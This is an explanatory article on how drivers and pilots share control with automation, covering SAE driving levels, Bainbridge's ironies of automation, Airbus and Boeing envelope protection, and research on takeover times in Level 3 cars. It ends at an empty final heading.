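# Human judgement and control in automated cars and aircraft when time is short

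## What the person and the machine each do, and why seconds matter

Automated cars and aircraft use computers to do part or all of the steering and speed control for the driver or pilot. Airliners have carried autopilots for decades, and most car makers now sell systems that hold a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Driverless taxis run in some American and Chinese cities, but nearly all other automated vehicles still need a person on board, who either supervises the machine or stands by to take over when it reaches its limits. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worked on this arrangement for half a century. The recurring difficulty is that a person who has not been driving or flying needs time to work out what is going on, and sometimes has only seconds.

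A driver on a congested motorway might switch on a system that does all the driving in slow traffic, then start reading messages. When the car approaches a crash scene that the system cannot handle, it sounds a warning and keeps driving for several seconds while the driver looks up, takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage. An airline pilot approaching the destination on autopilot waits until the runway is in sight, presses a button to disconnect the autopilot, and lands by hand. Both handovers are routine, but the pilot chose when to take over and had followed the approach all the way down, whereas the driver had been reading and had to take over when the system gave its warning.

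### The driving task and the SAE levels

The motorway case follows an example in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard from which the familiar "levels" of automation come. Its starting point is the dynamic driving task, meaning everything a driver does from moment to moment:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
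- watching the surroundings, which includes recognising what is there and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures

The task does not include choosing the destination or the time of travel. It also excludes the fallback, which means driving on or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or the car leaves its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed the system for).

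| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | The person in the driver's seat |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
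| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

A Level 5 system differs from a Level 4 system only in that it can drive wherever a typically skilled person could, rather than just within a limited operational design domain.

The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system recognises only some hazards, so the driver has to watch for the rest. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." This applies however much the car appears to do. Mercedes-Benz is about to offer American customers a system that drives from point to point, with early access in some Californian cities from December 2026. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, still classes it as driver assistance.

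At Level 3 the system becomes an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while it is on. The person becomes a fallback user, who may look away from the road but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. SAE International calls the required state "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring by pointing out that people hear a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having watched either. The fallback user should also react to some failures that come without a request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car hard to one side, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. After a takeover request the ADS can keep driving for "at least several seconds", and the standard gives no more exact figure. At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may sleep, because the system can perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually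 a controlled stop, without help.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the designers intend each party to do, and no test can confirm it. A fallback user who has fallen asleep is therefore still the fallback user, just as a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. The levels describe roles clearly but are a poor guide to whether people can fill them. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) looked at how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme and found that it is less clear to those groups than it is meant to be, though they concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

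Few people have ever been fallback users. In *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) counted three companies that had brought Level 3 to market: Honda in Japan in 2021, Mercedes-Benz in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW in Germany in 2024. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues report in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that some makers have since paused their Level 3 systems, blaming weak demand, costly hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. These narrow conditions also make handovers frequent, because road works, tunnels, merging lanes, bad weather and nightfall can each put a traffic-jam system outside the conditions it was designed for.

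### The division of work in the cockpit

An autopilot holds the heading, altitude and speed that the crew select, or follows a route that they have programmed. The crew must judge whether that path is still the right one. Many modern airliners also have flight envelope protection, software that limits what the pilot can command, for instance by stopping the nose from rising so far that the wings stall. This reverses the arrangement with the autopilot, because the machine backs up the person. The closest equivalent in a car is automatic emergency braking, which SAE International leaves out of its levels of driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

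In a two-pilot crew, the pilot flying manages the flight path, and the pilot monitoring watches it, cross-checks and speaks up. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats the pilot flying as still flying when the autopilot is on. If something else needs that pilot's attention, the FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017) advises handing the aircraft to the other pilot first, with a spoken assignment, a spoken acceptance and a short briefing on the aircraft's state. It also describes how a monitoring pilot takes over. If an approach is slightly too high, the monitoring pilot calls out the deviation. If two calls get no response, that pilot announces "I have control, going around" and climbs away.

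In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot monitoring* (2024) requires airline pilots to monitor whenever they are at the controls but not flying. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. ACT ARC (2016), a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, noted that material to help airlines teach flight-path monitoring had only recently appeared.

An airliner on autopilot looks more like Level 2 than Level 3 in the SAE table, even if the autopilot flies for ten hours, because the crew watches and remains the fallback throughout. Unlike the fallback user at Level 3, a pilot at the controls may not stop paying attention.

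### Losing track of the situation

Both schemes rely on a person who knows what is happening or can find out fast. This knowledge is usually called situation awareness, which Hua and colleagues define for drivers as an updated and meaningful understanding of the events around them. For example, a driver notices a lorry in the next lane, understands that it is drifting, and foresees that it will soon be in the way. A driver who looks up from a telephone may see the lorry at once but still need time for the other two steps.

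Complacency is a drop in vigilance that comes from relying on the machine too much. It develops when the system has worked so many times that checking it feels pointless. A supervisor who has lost track of what the machine and its surroundings are doing is out of the loop. Complacency often leads to this, but a diligent supervisor can also fall out of the loop through distraction or through a mode error, which is acting as though the system were in a different mode from its real one. For example, a driver who believes that lane-keeping is on when it has switched off has made a mode error.

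The FAA warns that pilots often do not notice when their monitoring has slipped, and that lapses occur in quiet periods as well as busy ones. Procedures can also cause lapses. One airline required a passenger announcement whenever an aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet, which distracted one pilot just when new altitude clearances and radio frequencies were likely to arrive. The airline dropped the rule once it saw the effect.

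People sometimes stay attentive when a machine takes over. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, behind a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car. A hidden professional driver drove the car on public roads, imitating a Level 3 traffic-jam system. The participants were allowed to take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road, but they mostly kept watching traffic and thinking ahead, much as Level 2 drivers should. However, they were experts on a short trip, and they were describing their thoughts to an experimenter in the next seat. An ordinary commuter who has owned such a car for a few months has far less reason to stay alert.

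### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of why the arrangement goes wrong is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It is mainly about process plants such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" not chosen to suit a person. The remaining tasks are usually to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.

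A person needs skill with the controls to take over, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting. After enough time spent only watching, the same operator overshoots and corrects as a beginner would, so the process swings back and forth around the target. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by operating it.

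Even a skilled operator needs time to build a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act at once after a long spell of automatic running has had no such preparation and acts on very little information.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a computer was given the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions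 as they happen.

Her last irony is that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at taking over. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's experiments, and its points apply to pilots and drivers to different degrees. Its point that skills fade fits airline pilots well, since they may fly by hand for only a few minutes of a long flight. It fits the owner of a traffic-jam system less well, because that person still drives by hand on most roads. The problem of taking over without a current picture of the situation applies to both, and probably more to the driver, who is allowed to look away. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the critique to training and procedures.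 It argues that designers use these to suppress variation in how people work, yet training and procedures succeed only because people adapt. Bainbridge made a similar point when she wrote that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

### How much time there is

How much these problems matter depends on how much time is available. A car at 130 km/h travels about 36 metres each second, and an airliner cruising at 900 km/h travels 250 metres.

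| Time available | Typical event | Car at 130 km/h | Airliner at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | A car cuts in | 36 m | 250 m |
| 10 seconds | A planned handover at Level 3 | 360 m | 2.5 km |
| 25 seconds | A collision warning in the air | 900 m | 6.3 km |
| 10 minutes | A fault in cruise | 22 km | 150 km |

The ten-second row reflects UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. Hua and colleagues report that the regulation requires at least ten seconds for a transition of control. The collision warning is a resolution advisory, an instruction from the aircraft's own avoidance system to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Two airliners flying head-on approach each other at 500 metres per second, so a 25-second warning starts when they are 12.5 kilometres apart.

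The aircraft travels much farther in every row, but it is usually safer when something unexpected happens because the sky around it is mostly empty. The 360 metres in front of a car may hold a dozen other vehicles. The car's large advantage is that it can stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying until someone solves the problem. Braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 80 metres to stop from 130 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect.

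Bainbridge matched the kind of response to the time available. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she held that only a reliable automatic response will do, however expensive, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Somewhat slower failures leave time for well-drilled responses that need little thought, which people must practise often in a realistic simulator. When the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and decide what to do. By this scheme, the machine or a driver who was already watching should handle the cut-in, and a drilled pilot should handle the collision warning. The fault in cruise leaves time for human judgement. The ten-second handover is awkward because an ordinary driver, who has not drilled for it and does not have a current picture of the situation,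 must produce something between a reflex and a decision.

### Control, oversight and responsibility

People discussing these cases often use "control" for three different things. Control in the narrow sense is directing the vehicle's path at a given moment. Oversight is watching whoever or whatever has control and being able to step in. Responsibility is the duty to see that the trip goes safely and to answer for the result.

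SAE International deliberately avoids the everyday use of "control" because the word has separate technical, legal and popular meanings, and telling drivers that they do "not have control" may wrongly suggest that they have lost all authority. Aviation uses the word more broadly. In the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, whether the autopilot is on or off, because setting the autopilot counts as directing the path. In the same guidance, the FAA says that pilots are always responsible for the flight path, and warns airlines that policies dealing only with the use of automation can seem to shift that responsibility to the machine.

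The arrangements differ in who has control, oversight and responsibility. In an airliner on autopilot, the machine moves the control surfaces while the pilots keep oversight and responsibility. A Level 2 driver has the same role, but alone and usually without special training. If a car cuts in one second ahead, that driver may be fully responsible and properly attentive and still have only 36 metres in which to take control. At Level 3 the machine handles both control and oversight, and the fallback user has to respond only to a request to take over or to an obvious failure in the car, such as the burst tyre. The SAE levels are technical definitions and don't determine who is legally responsible for a crash in the seconds before that response.

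## Choosing which part of the job the person keeps

A designer who automates a car or an aircraft must first decide which tasks the machine will do and which the person will keep. Human factors researchers call this function allocation. Bainbridge complained that designers often make this choice by default. Researchers have looked for a better method since 1951.

### Fitts's list

That year the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. It includes 11 statements about what people did better than the machines of the day, or the reverse.

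| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
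| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list assigns each task to whichever party does it better. On a motorway, the machine would steadily hold the car's lane and its distance from the car ahead, and the person would handle the occasional crash scene. A Level 3 car divides the work roughly this way.

However, the person can only judge the crash scene well with some idea of what the traffic was doing beforehand. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that Fitts and his co-authors had urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. Fitts's team argued that a controller in an emergency needs to have understood the traffic for a short time before the emergency began. They also predicted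 that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and they recommended giving people active tasks to keep them alert. They published these warnings 32 years before Bainbridge's paper, but most later writers cited the list without them.

Parts of the list by Fitts's group are out of date, because computers now recognise patterns and reason inductively. The group had said that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, object more fundamentally to the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They argue that giving a task to a machine changes the work that remains and creates new weaknesses in the person doing it. For example, a driver who would judge a crash scene well while driving will judge it worse after reading for twenty minutes while the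 car drives.

De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of this kind do not help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function. They defend the list as a good description of how designers automate routine work and leave people the diagnosis and planning. The description may be accurate, but it does not help much with takeovers, where the main problem is how the automation has affected the person's readiness. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that making the list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

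### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job by stages instead of by talents. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each one to a different degree.

Automation of the deciding stage can be rated on a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the person decides without help. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the top, the computer decides and acts without telling anyone.

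Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to check first how each combination would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then to consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They were more willing to automate the first two stages than risky decisions, but made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond.

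A lane change in a car and a resolution advisory, a collision warning in the cockpit, show how the scheme works. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a driver assistance feature that can start a lane change by itself to overtake a slower vehicle or reach the lane for an exit.

| Stage | Mercedes-Benz lane change | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
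| Gathering information | Car's sensors, with the driver also watching | Radio replies from nearby aircraft |
| Analysing it | Car judges gaps and speeds; driver checks | Computer predicts whether the paths will come too close |
| Deciding | Car chooses the moment; driver can overrule it | Computer chooses one instruction |
| Acting | Car steers | Pilot flies the manoeuvre on most airliners |

The Mercedes-Benz handles all four stages, and the driver checks each one. BMW sells a similar feature that differs at the deciding stage. S&P Global, a market research company, reports that the driver confirms BMW's lane changes with a glance. The BMW therefore needs approval before it changes lanes, whereas the Mercedes-Benz driver has to notice a bad decision and stop it. Confirming with a glance also involves the BMW driver in the manoeuvre before it starts.

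In the aircraft, the computer chooses the manoeuvre and the pilot flies it, which is nearly the reverse of what Fitts's list would recommend. The computers on the two aircraft have to coordinate opposite directions within seconds, which two crews could not reliably do by talking. The pilot has little to work out but can still refuse an instruction that is plainly unsafe. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre.

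The scheme describes how people and machines share the work at a single moment. It is less useful for a Level 3 car, where the person does none of the four stages for half an hour and may then have to resume all four within ten seconds.

### Supervise, stand by or ride

A car designer can ask the person to supervise constantly, to stand by as a fallback user, or to do nothing at all.

In the Level 2 design, the driver supervises constantly, and so already knows what the traffic is doing and can catch mistakes that the system cannot detect. The maker can therefore offer help on city streets and at junctions, where the software is useful but not yet reliable enough to drive alone. The hardware is also cheaper because the driver is the backup, but all these advantages depend on the driver actually watching.

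Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, tested that assumption in autumn 2012 and described the results in *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Employees used automated Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. Many found the commute less tiring, but they did not pay attention as promised. One volunteer turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop so he could charge his phone. Google decided to build cars that needed no human driver, partly because such cars could also carry people who cannot drive.

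Google told the volunteers in the trial to watch the road throughout, which is the Level 2 role. The trial is therefore more direct evidence against requiring constant supervision than against Level 3, where the person is allowed to look away. Waymo, however, presents it as a reason to avoid handovers altogether.

The argument for skipping Level 3 is that a person who has looked away may not be ready to take over. The maker tells the fallback user to be ready but also says that it is fine to watch a film. As the system improves, the person becomes more absorbed in other things and gets less practice at taking over. Waymo cites a US government study in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 mph, a car covers nearly 500 metres in that time. Even then, the driver may be holding the wheel without understanding the situation.

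Defenders of Level 3 answer that the system can give a long enough warning and stop the car by itself if nobody responds. They can add that Level 3 places more realistic demands on people than Level 2, since they do not have to spend hours watching a machine that rarely fails. It also gives them time to do something else.

A warning works only for limits the system can foresee, such as a tunnel on the map, and not for a burst tyre. The automatic stop covers more cases, but its safety depends on where the car stops. Stopping in lane is a modest risk in slow traffic but a serious one on a motorway where traffic is moving at 130 km/h. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that UN Regulation 157 raises the maximum speed for Level 3 driving from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre.

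If the car can stop itself safely in every situation it may meet, the person is no longer needed for safety and only keeps the journey going. The car is then close to Level 4 within its operational design domain. If stopping is sometimes dangerous, safety still depends on the person, and it matters if they are watching a film. The case for Level 3 is therefore most convincing in slow traffic, where stopping is less dangerous and where the first products operated.

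A Level 4 car does not rely on a human fallback, so the handover problem disappears, and children or blind people can travel without a driver. But the designer has to build a car that can handle every failure itself, and has to limit where it drives until it can. An odd situation that a person on board would resolve in a moment may leave the car standing still, although staff can sometimes advise it remotely.

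### The retreat from Level 3 products

Two of the three companies that had brought Level 3 to market moved away from it in 2026. In January, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz had temporarily scrapped its system, Drive Pilot. BMW decided to drop its system from the updated 7 Series. S&P Global reports that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

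The companies mostly gave commercial reasons. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable, though BMW would pursue it if that changed. Stellantis cited high costs, the difficulty of validating the system and limited customer interest. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the value to customers and American regulation, which requires companies to certify such systems state by state.

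Drive Pilot's operating limits help explain the weak demand. According to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, it worked only at speeds up to 64 km/h, on congested motorways with detailed maps, in daylight and good weather. Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h. German buyers paid €5,000 to €9,000 for the option and Americans paid $2,500 a year, but it gave them no relief on long, clear motorway drives.

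Level 3 is also expensive to build. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz would have to add fully redundant steering, braking and power to turn its newer driver assistance system into a Level 3 system. The car needs these duplicates to keep driving safely after a fault while the fallback user gets ready to take over. The manufacturer also takes on liability while a Level 3 system is driving, which gives it another reason to limit the conditions in which the system can operate.

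The replacements do more of the driving but require the person to watch. Mercedes-Benz's new motorway feature allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, as does BMW's. Ashby reports that Mercedes-Benz's point-to-point system will handle junctions and traffic lights. A limited American version of that system costs $1,950, according to CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* (2026).

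Mercedes-Benz initially described its move as a pause. It told WardsAuto that its engineers would work on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, as well as on Level 4. But by November 2026, according to 凤凰网, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying that the early Level 3 system was of limited use and that Mercedes planned to go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030.

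General Motors, by contrast, could offer eyes-off motorway driving on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ as early as 2028, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026). The company plans to extend the feature to petrol models but has set no date. S&P Global expects Level 3 to remain a niche until 2030, with better prospects later as sensors get cheaper and computers more powerful.

The withdrawals provide little evidence about whether fallback users can take over safely. BMW had already cited safety concerns when it postponed Level 3 for its iX electric car in 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that human factors problems contributed to the commercial ones, since drivers can't relax much when a system keeps handing the driving back. But the makers have moved towards constant supervision by the driver, which Google's volunteers handled badly, and are relying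 on driver monitoring to produce a better result.

### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

In airliners with flight envelope protection, the designer must also decide whether the pilot can override the software's limits. Airbus and Boeing chose differently for their fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the control surfaces.

Airbus has used hard limits since the A320, which entered service in 1988. In the normal mode, a pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back gets close to the most lift the wing can produce but cannot stall the aircraft. The software also limits the bank angle to 67 degrees and, with the flaps and slats retracted, limits the load on the airframe to 2.5 times the force of gravity.

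The Boeing 777, which followed in 1995, has soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards level, but a pilot who turns it hard enough can bank further. As the aircraft slows towards a stall, the column shakes as a warning and the nose drops unless the pilot keeps pulling back, but a pilot who does keep pulling can still stall the aircraft.

Hard limits protect against pilots' mistakes, especially a startled pilot's violent pull on the controls. They also save time when a warning sounds because the ground is close. An Airbus pilot can pull fully back at once, whereas a Boeing pilot has to pull hard while staying short of the stall. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines and came down on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain could pull fully back near the water without stalling. But the software also softened his last nose-up commands, so the aircraft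 hit the water with its nose lower than he commanded.

Soft limits protect against errors in the software or its sensors, and against emergencies the designers did not foresee. In 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising when one unit sent false readings of the wing's angle to the air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The captain reported that he pulled back immediately but that the aircraft did not respond at first.

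Going past a limit can occasionally save an aircraft. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, an older design without these protections, went into a dive over the Pacific. The crew pulled out of it at up to about five times the force of gravity, twice the Airbus limit. This damaged the tail, but they landed safely. However, a hard limit on bank angle might have stopped the roll that led to the dive.

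When an Airbus's computers detect certain sensor or system failures, they switch to a mode with fewer protections, in which the pilot can stall the aircraft. The crew then has to recognise the change while dealing with the fault. A Boeing pilot can override the software, but this is only useful if the pilot can tell within a few seconds whether the software is wrong.

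## How much warning a driver needs to take over

A pilot who overrides the flight software has already been watching the instruments, but the driver of a Level 3 car may be reading when the takeover request sounds. The request has to come early enough for the driver to work out what is happening on the road and then respond.

### From the signal to the first useful action

To take over, the driver notices the signal, looks up, puts hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, understands the scene, chooses what to do and does it. These steps overlap, and drivers do not always take them in that order.

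In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed many of these steps separately. They put 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a German driving simulator, in which the car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. Some drivers read newspaper articles on a tablet, and others played Tetris, which the researchers chose because people find it hard to stop. The table shows how long it took 90% of the most distracted drivers to complete each step.

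| Step | Time after the takeover request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that many drivers drove for several seconds before checking their speed or what was behind them. A driver who has not yet checked can brake, but cannot safely swerve into the next lane without knowing whether it is free.

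A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign that a driver understands the situation. Another group in the experiment drove manually throughout and received warnings at the same points. Those drivers also took a while to check their mirrors and speed, but the distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer. When a critical event followed the request to take over, the drivers of the automated cars braked as promptly as the manual drivers.

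Hands on the wheel are even weaker evidence that a driver understands the scene, because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes from one traffic situation to another. If drivers had to understand the scene before they reached for the wheel, a complicated scene would slow them down. The review therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or moving the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel.

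Drivers can still crash after making a deliberate input within the time allowed. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, gave 30 drivers in a simulator five seconds' warning of two crashed vehicles on a motorway bend, with the car travelling at 110 km/h. All but one of the drivers responded within the five seconds, but four hit the wreckage, so at least three crashed despite taking over in time.

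The control drivers used to take over also made a difference. On average, the ten who had to press a pedal took 1.0 seconds, the ten who had to turn the wheel took 2.0 seconds and the ten who had to press a button took 2.5 seconds. Three of the collisions happened in the button group, one in the wheel group and none in the pedal group. The groups are small, but the result makes sense, since a driver who brakes to take over has already begun to deal with the hazard.

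### Takeover time plus a buffer

The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment at which the driver must be in control, for example because the car has reached a blocked lane. Liang and colleagues split it into two parts:

Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver takes over. A driver who has a budget of seven seconds and takes over after three has four seconds left to brake or change lanes. Researchers can work out the buffer afterwards by subtraction, but a car has to predict the takeover time and set a buffer before it sends the request.

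Most of the warning time is for the manoeuvre the driver makes after taking over. Liang and colleagues collected the warning times recommended in earlier experiments, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers in those experiments took over after 2.65 seconds, which left a buffer of 6 seconds. Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds, following a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, although that study found that drivers given 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the situation.

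Drivers who have more time to take over also take longer, so an engineer can't set the warning time simply by measuring how fast drivers are and adding a margin. An early review by Eriksson and Stanton found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds in experiments that gave three seconds' warning and 3.04 seconds in those that gave seven. The extra four seconds of warning therefore left drivers only about two more seconds after taking over, because they used the rest beforehand. They may have used that time to look around, so it was not necessarily wasted.

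### How long drivers take

Early experiments mostly tested emergencies. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied routine handovers, in which nothing is wrong and the car returns control to the driver, for example before a motorway exit. They asked 26 drivers either to monitor the system or to read a newspaper, and then to resume control when prompted. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more.

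The slowest driver may have been able to respond sooner, since there was no reason to hurry. But the range of response times supported the researchers' main point that designers had stopped planning for all drivers and were planning for the average one.

Two years later, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers could take their time.

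Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which shows what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | 0.49 s longer |
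| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration are each based on five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect. The difference between handheld devices and other visual tasks is useful in practice because a driver watching a film on the car's own screen has nothing to put down, and the car can switch the film off.

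Drivers also took over faster when the situation was urgent, averaging 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A short takeover time may therefore mean either that the driver was alert or that the car signalled too late and the driver grabbed the wheel.

### Why the average misleads

A few drivers take far longer than the rest, so a graph of takeover times has a long tail on the slow side. Several experiments have found an average takeover time close to 3 seconds, with a standard deviation close to 1.5 seconds. If takeover times had exactly those values and followed a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for data with such a tail, half of all drivers would take over within 2.7 seconds. But one in a hundred would need more than 8 seconds, and one in a thousand more than 11.5. If 100,000 cars each made one request a day, about 100 drivers a day would need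 more than 11.5 seconds.

The curve is only an illustration, and nobody has enough data to say how long the real tail is. Zhang and colleagues worked with group averages, so some individuals were slower than even their slowest figure. Two members of the team, Martens and Zhang, made this point in a later lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), warning that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The average gives little direct information about them.

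Zhang and colleagues found that the average and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Whatever slows the typical driver, such as holding a phone, probably also makes takeover times vary more, so the slowest drivers are delayed by more than the average. If phones add 1.3 seconds on average, adding 1.3 seconds of warning is therefore not enough for the slowest phone users.

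In the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, the simulated car stopped by itself if nobody had taken over within ten seconds. This happened several times, even though the drivers knew the experiment was about takeovers.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. This may not matter much for average response time. Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators did not produce significantly different times, and Kuehn and colleagues cite evidence that simulator times correlate well with those in real vehicles.

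Liang and colleagues' review cites four manufacturers' tests of real automated cars, in which 1,143 takeovers took an average of about 1.1 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The difference may be due more to drivers' attention than to the use of simulators, since people testing a prototype usually watch the road, whereas the participants in simulators were often busy with something else.

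Simulators give weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because nobody can get hurt, participants expect something to happen, and takeover requests come often. An owner might go weeks without an urgent request, and by then the practice effect in the table above would probably have faded. The owner may also be asleep, or may have learned that the car usually doesn't need help.

Recordings from ordinary driving avoid some of these problems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 driver assistance. They analysed 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For each case, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5%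 of cases, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the assistance switched off was lower than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

This does not mean that the drivers made matters worse, because a car that is closing in keeps doing so until the brakes take effect. The recordings show that the danger often peaks after the point at which most experiments stop timing. They also come from Level 2, where drivers should already be watching the road and often act without any request. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to intervene before the system switched off. A Level 3 driver who has been reading would be less ready to take over.

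### When no warning comes

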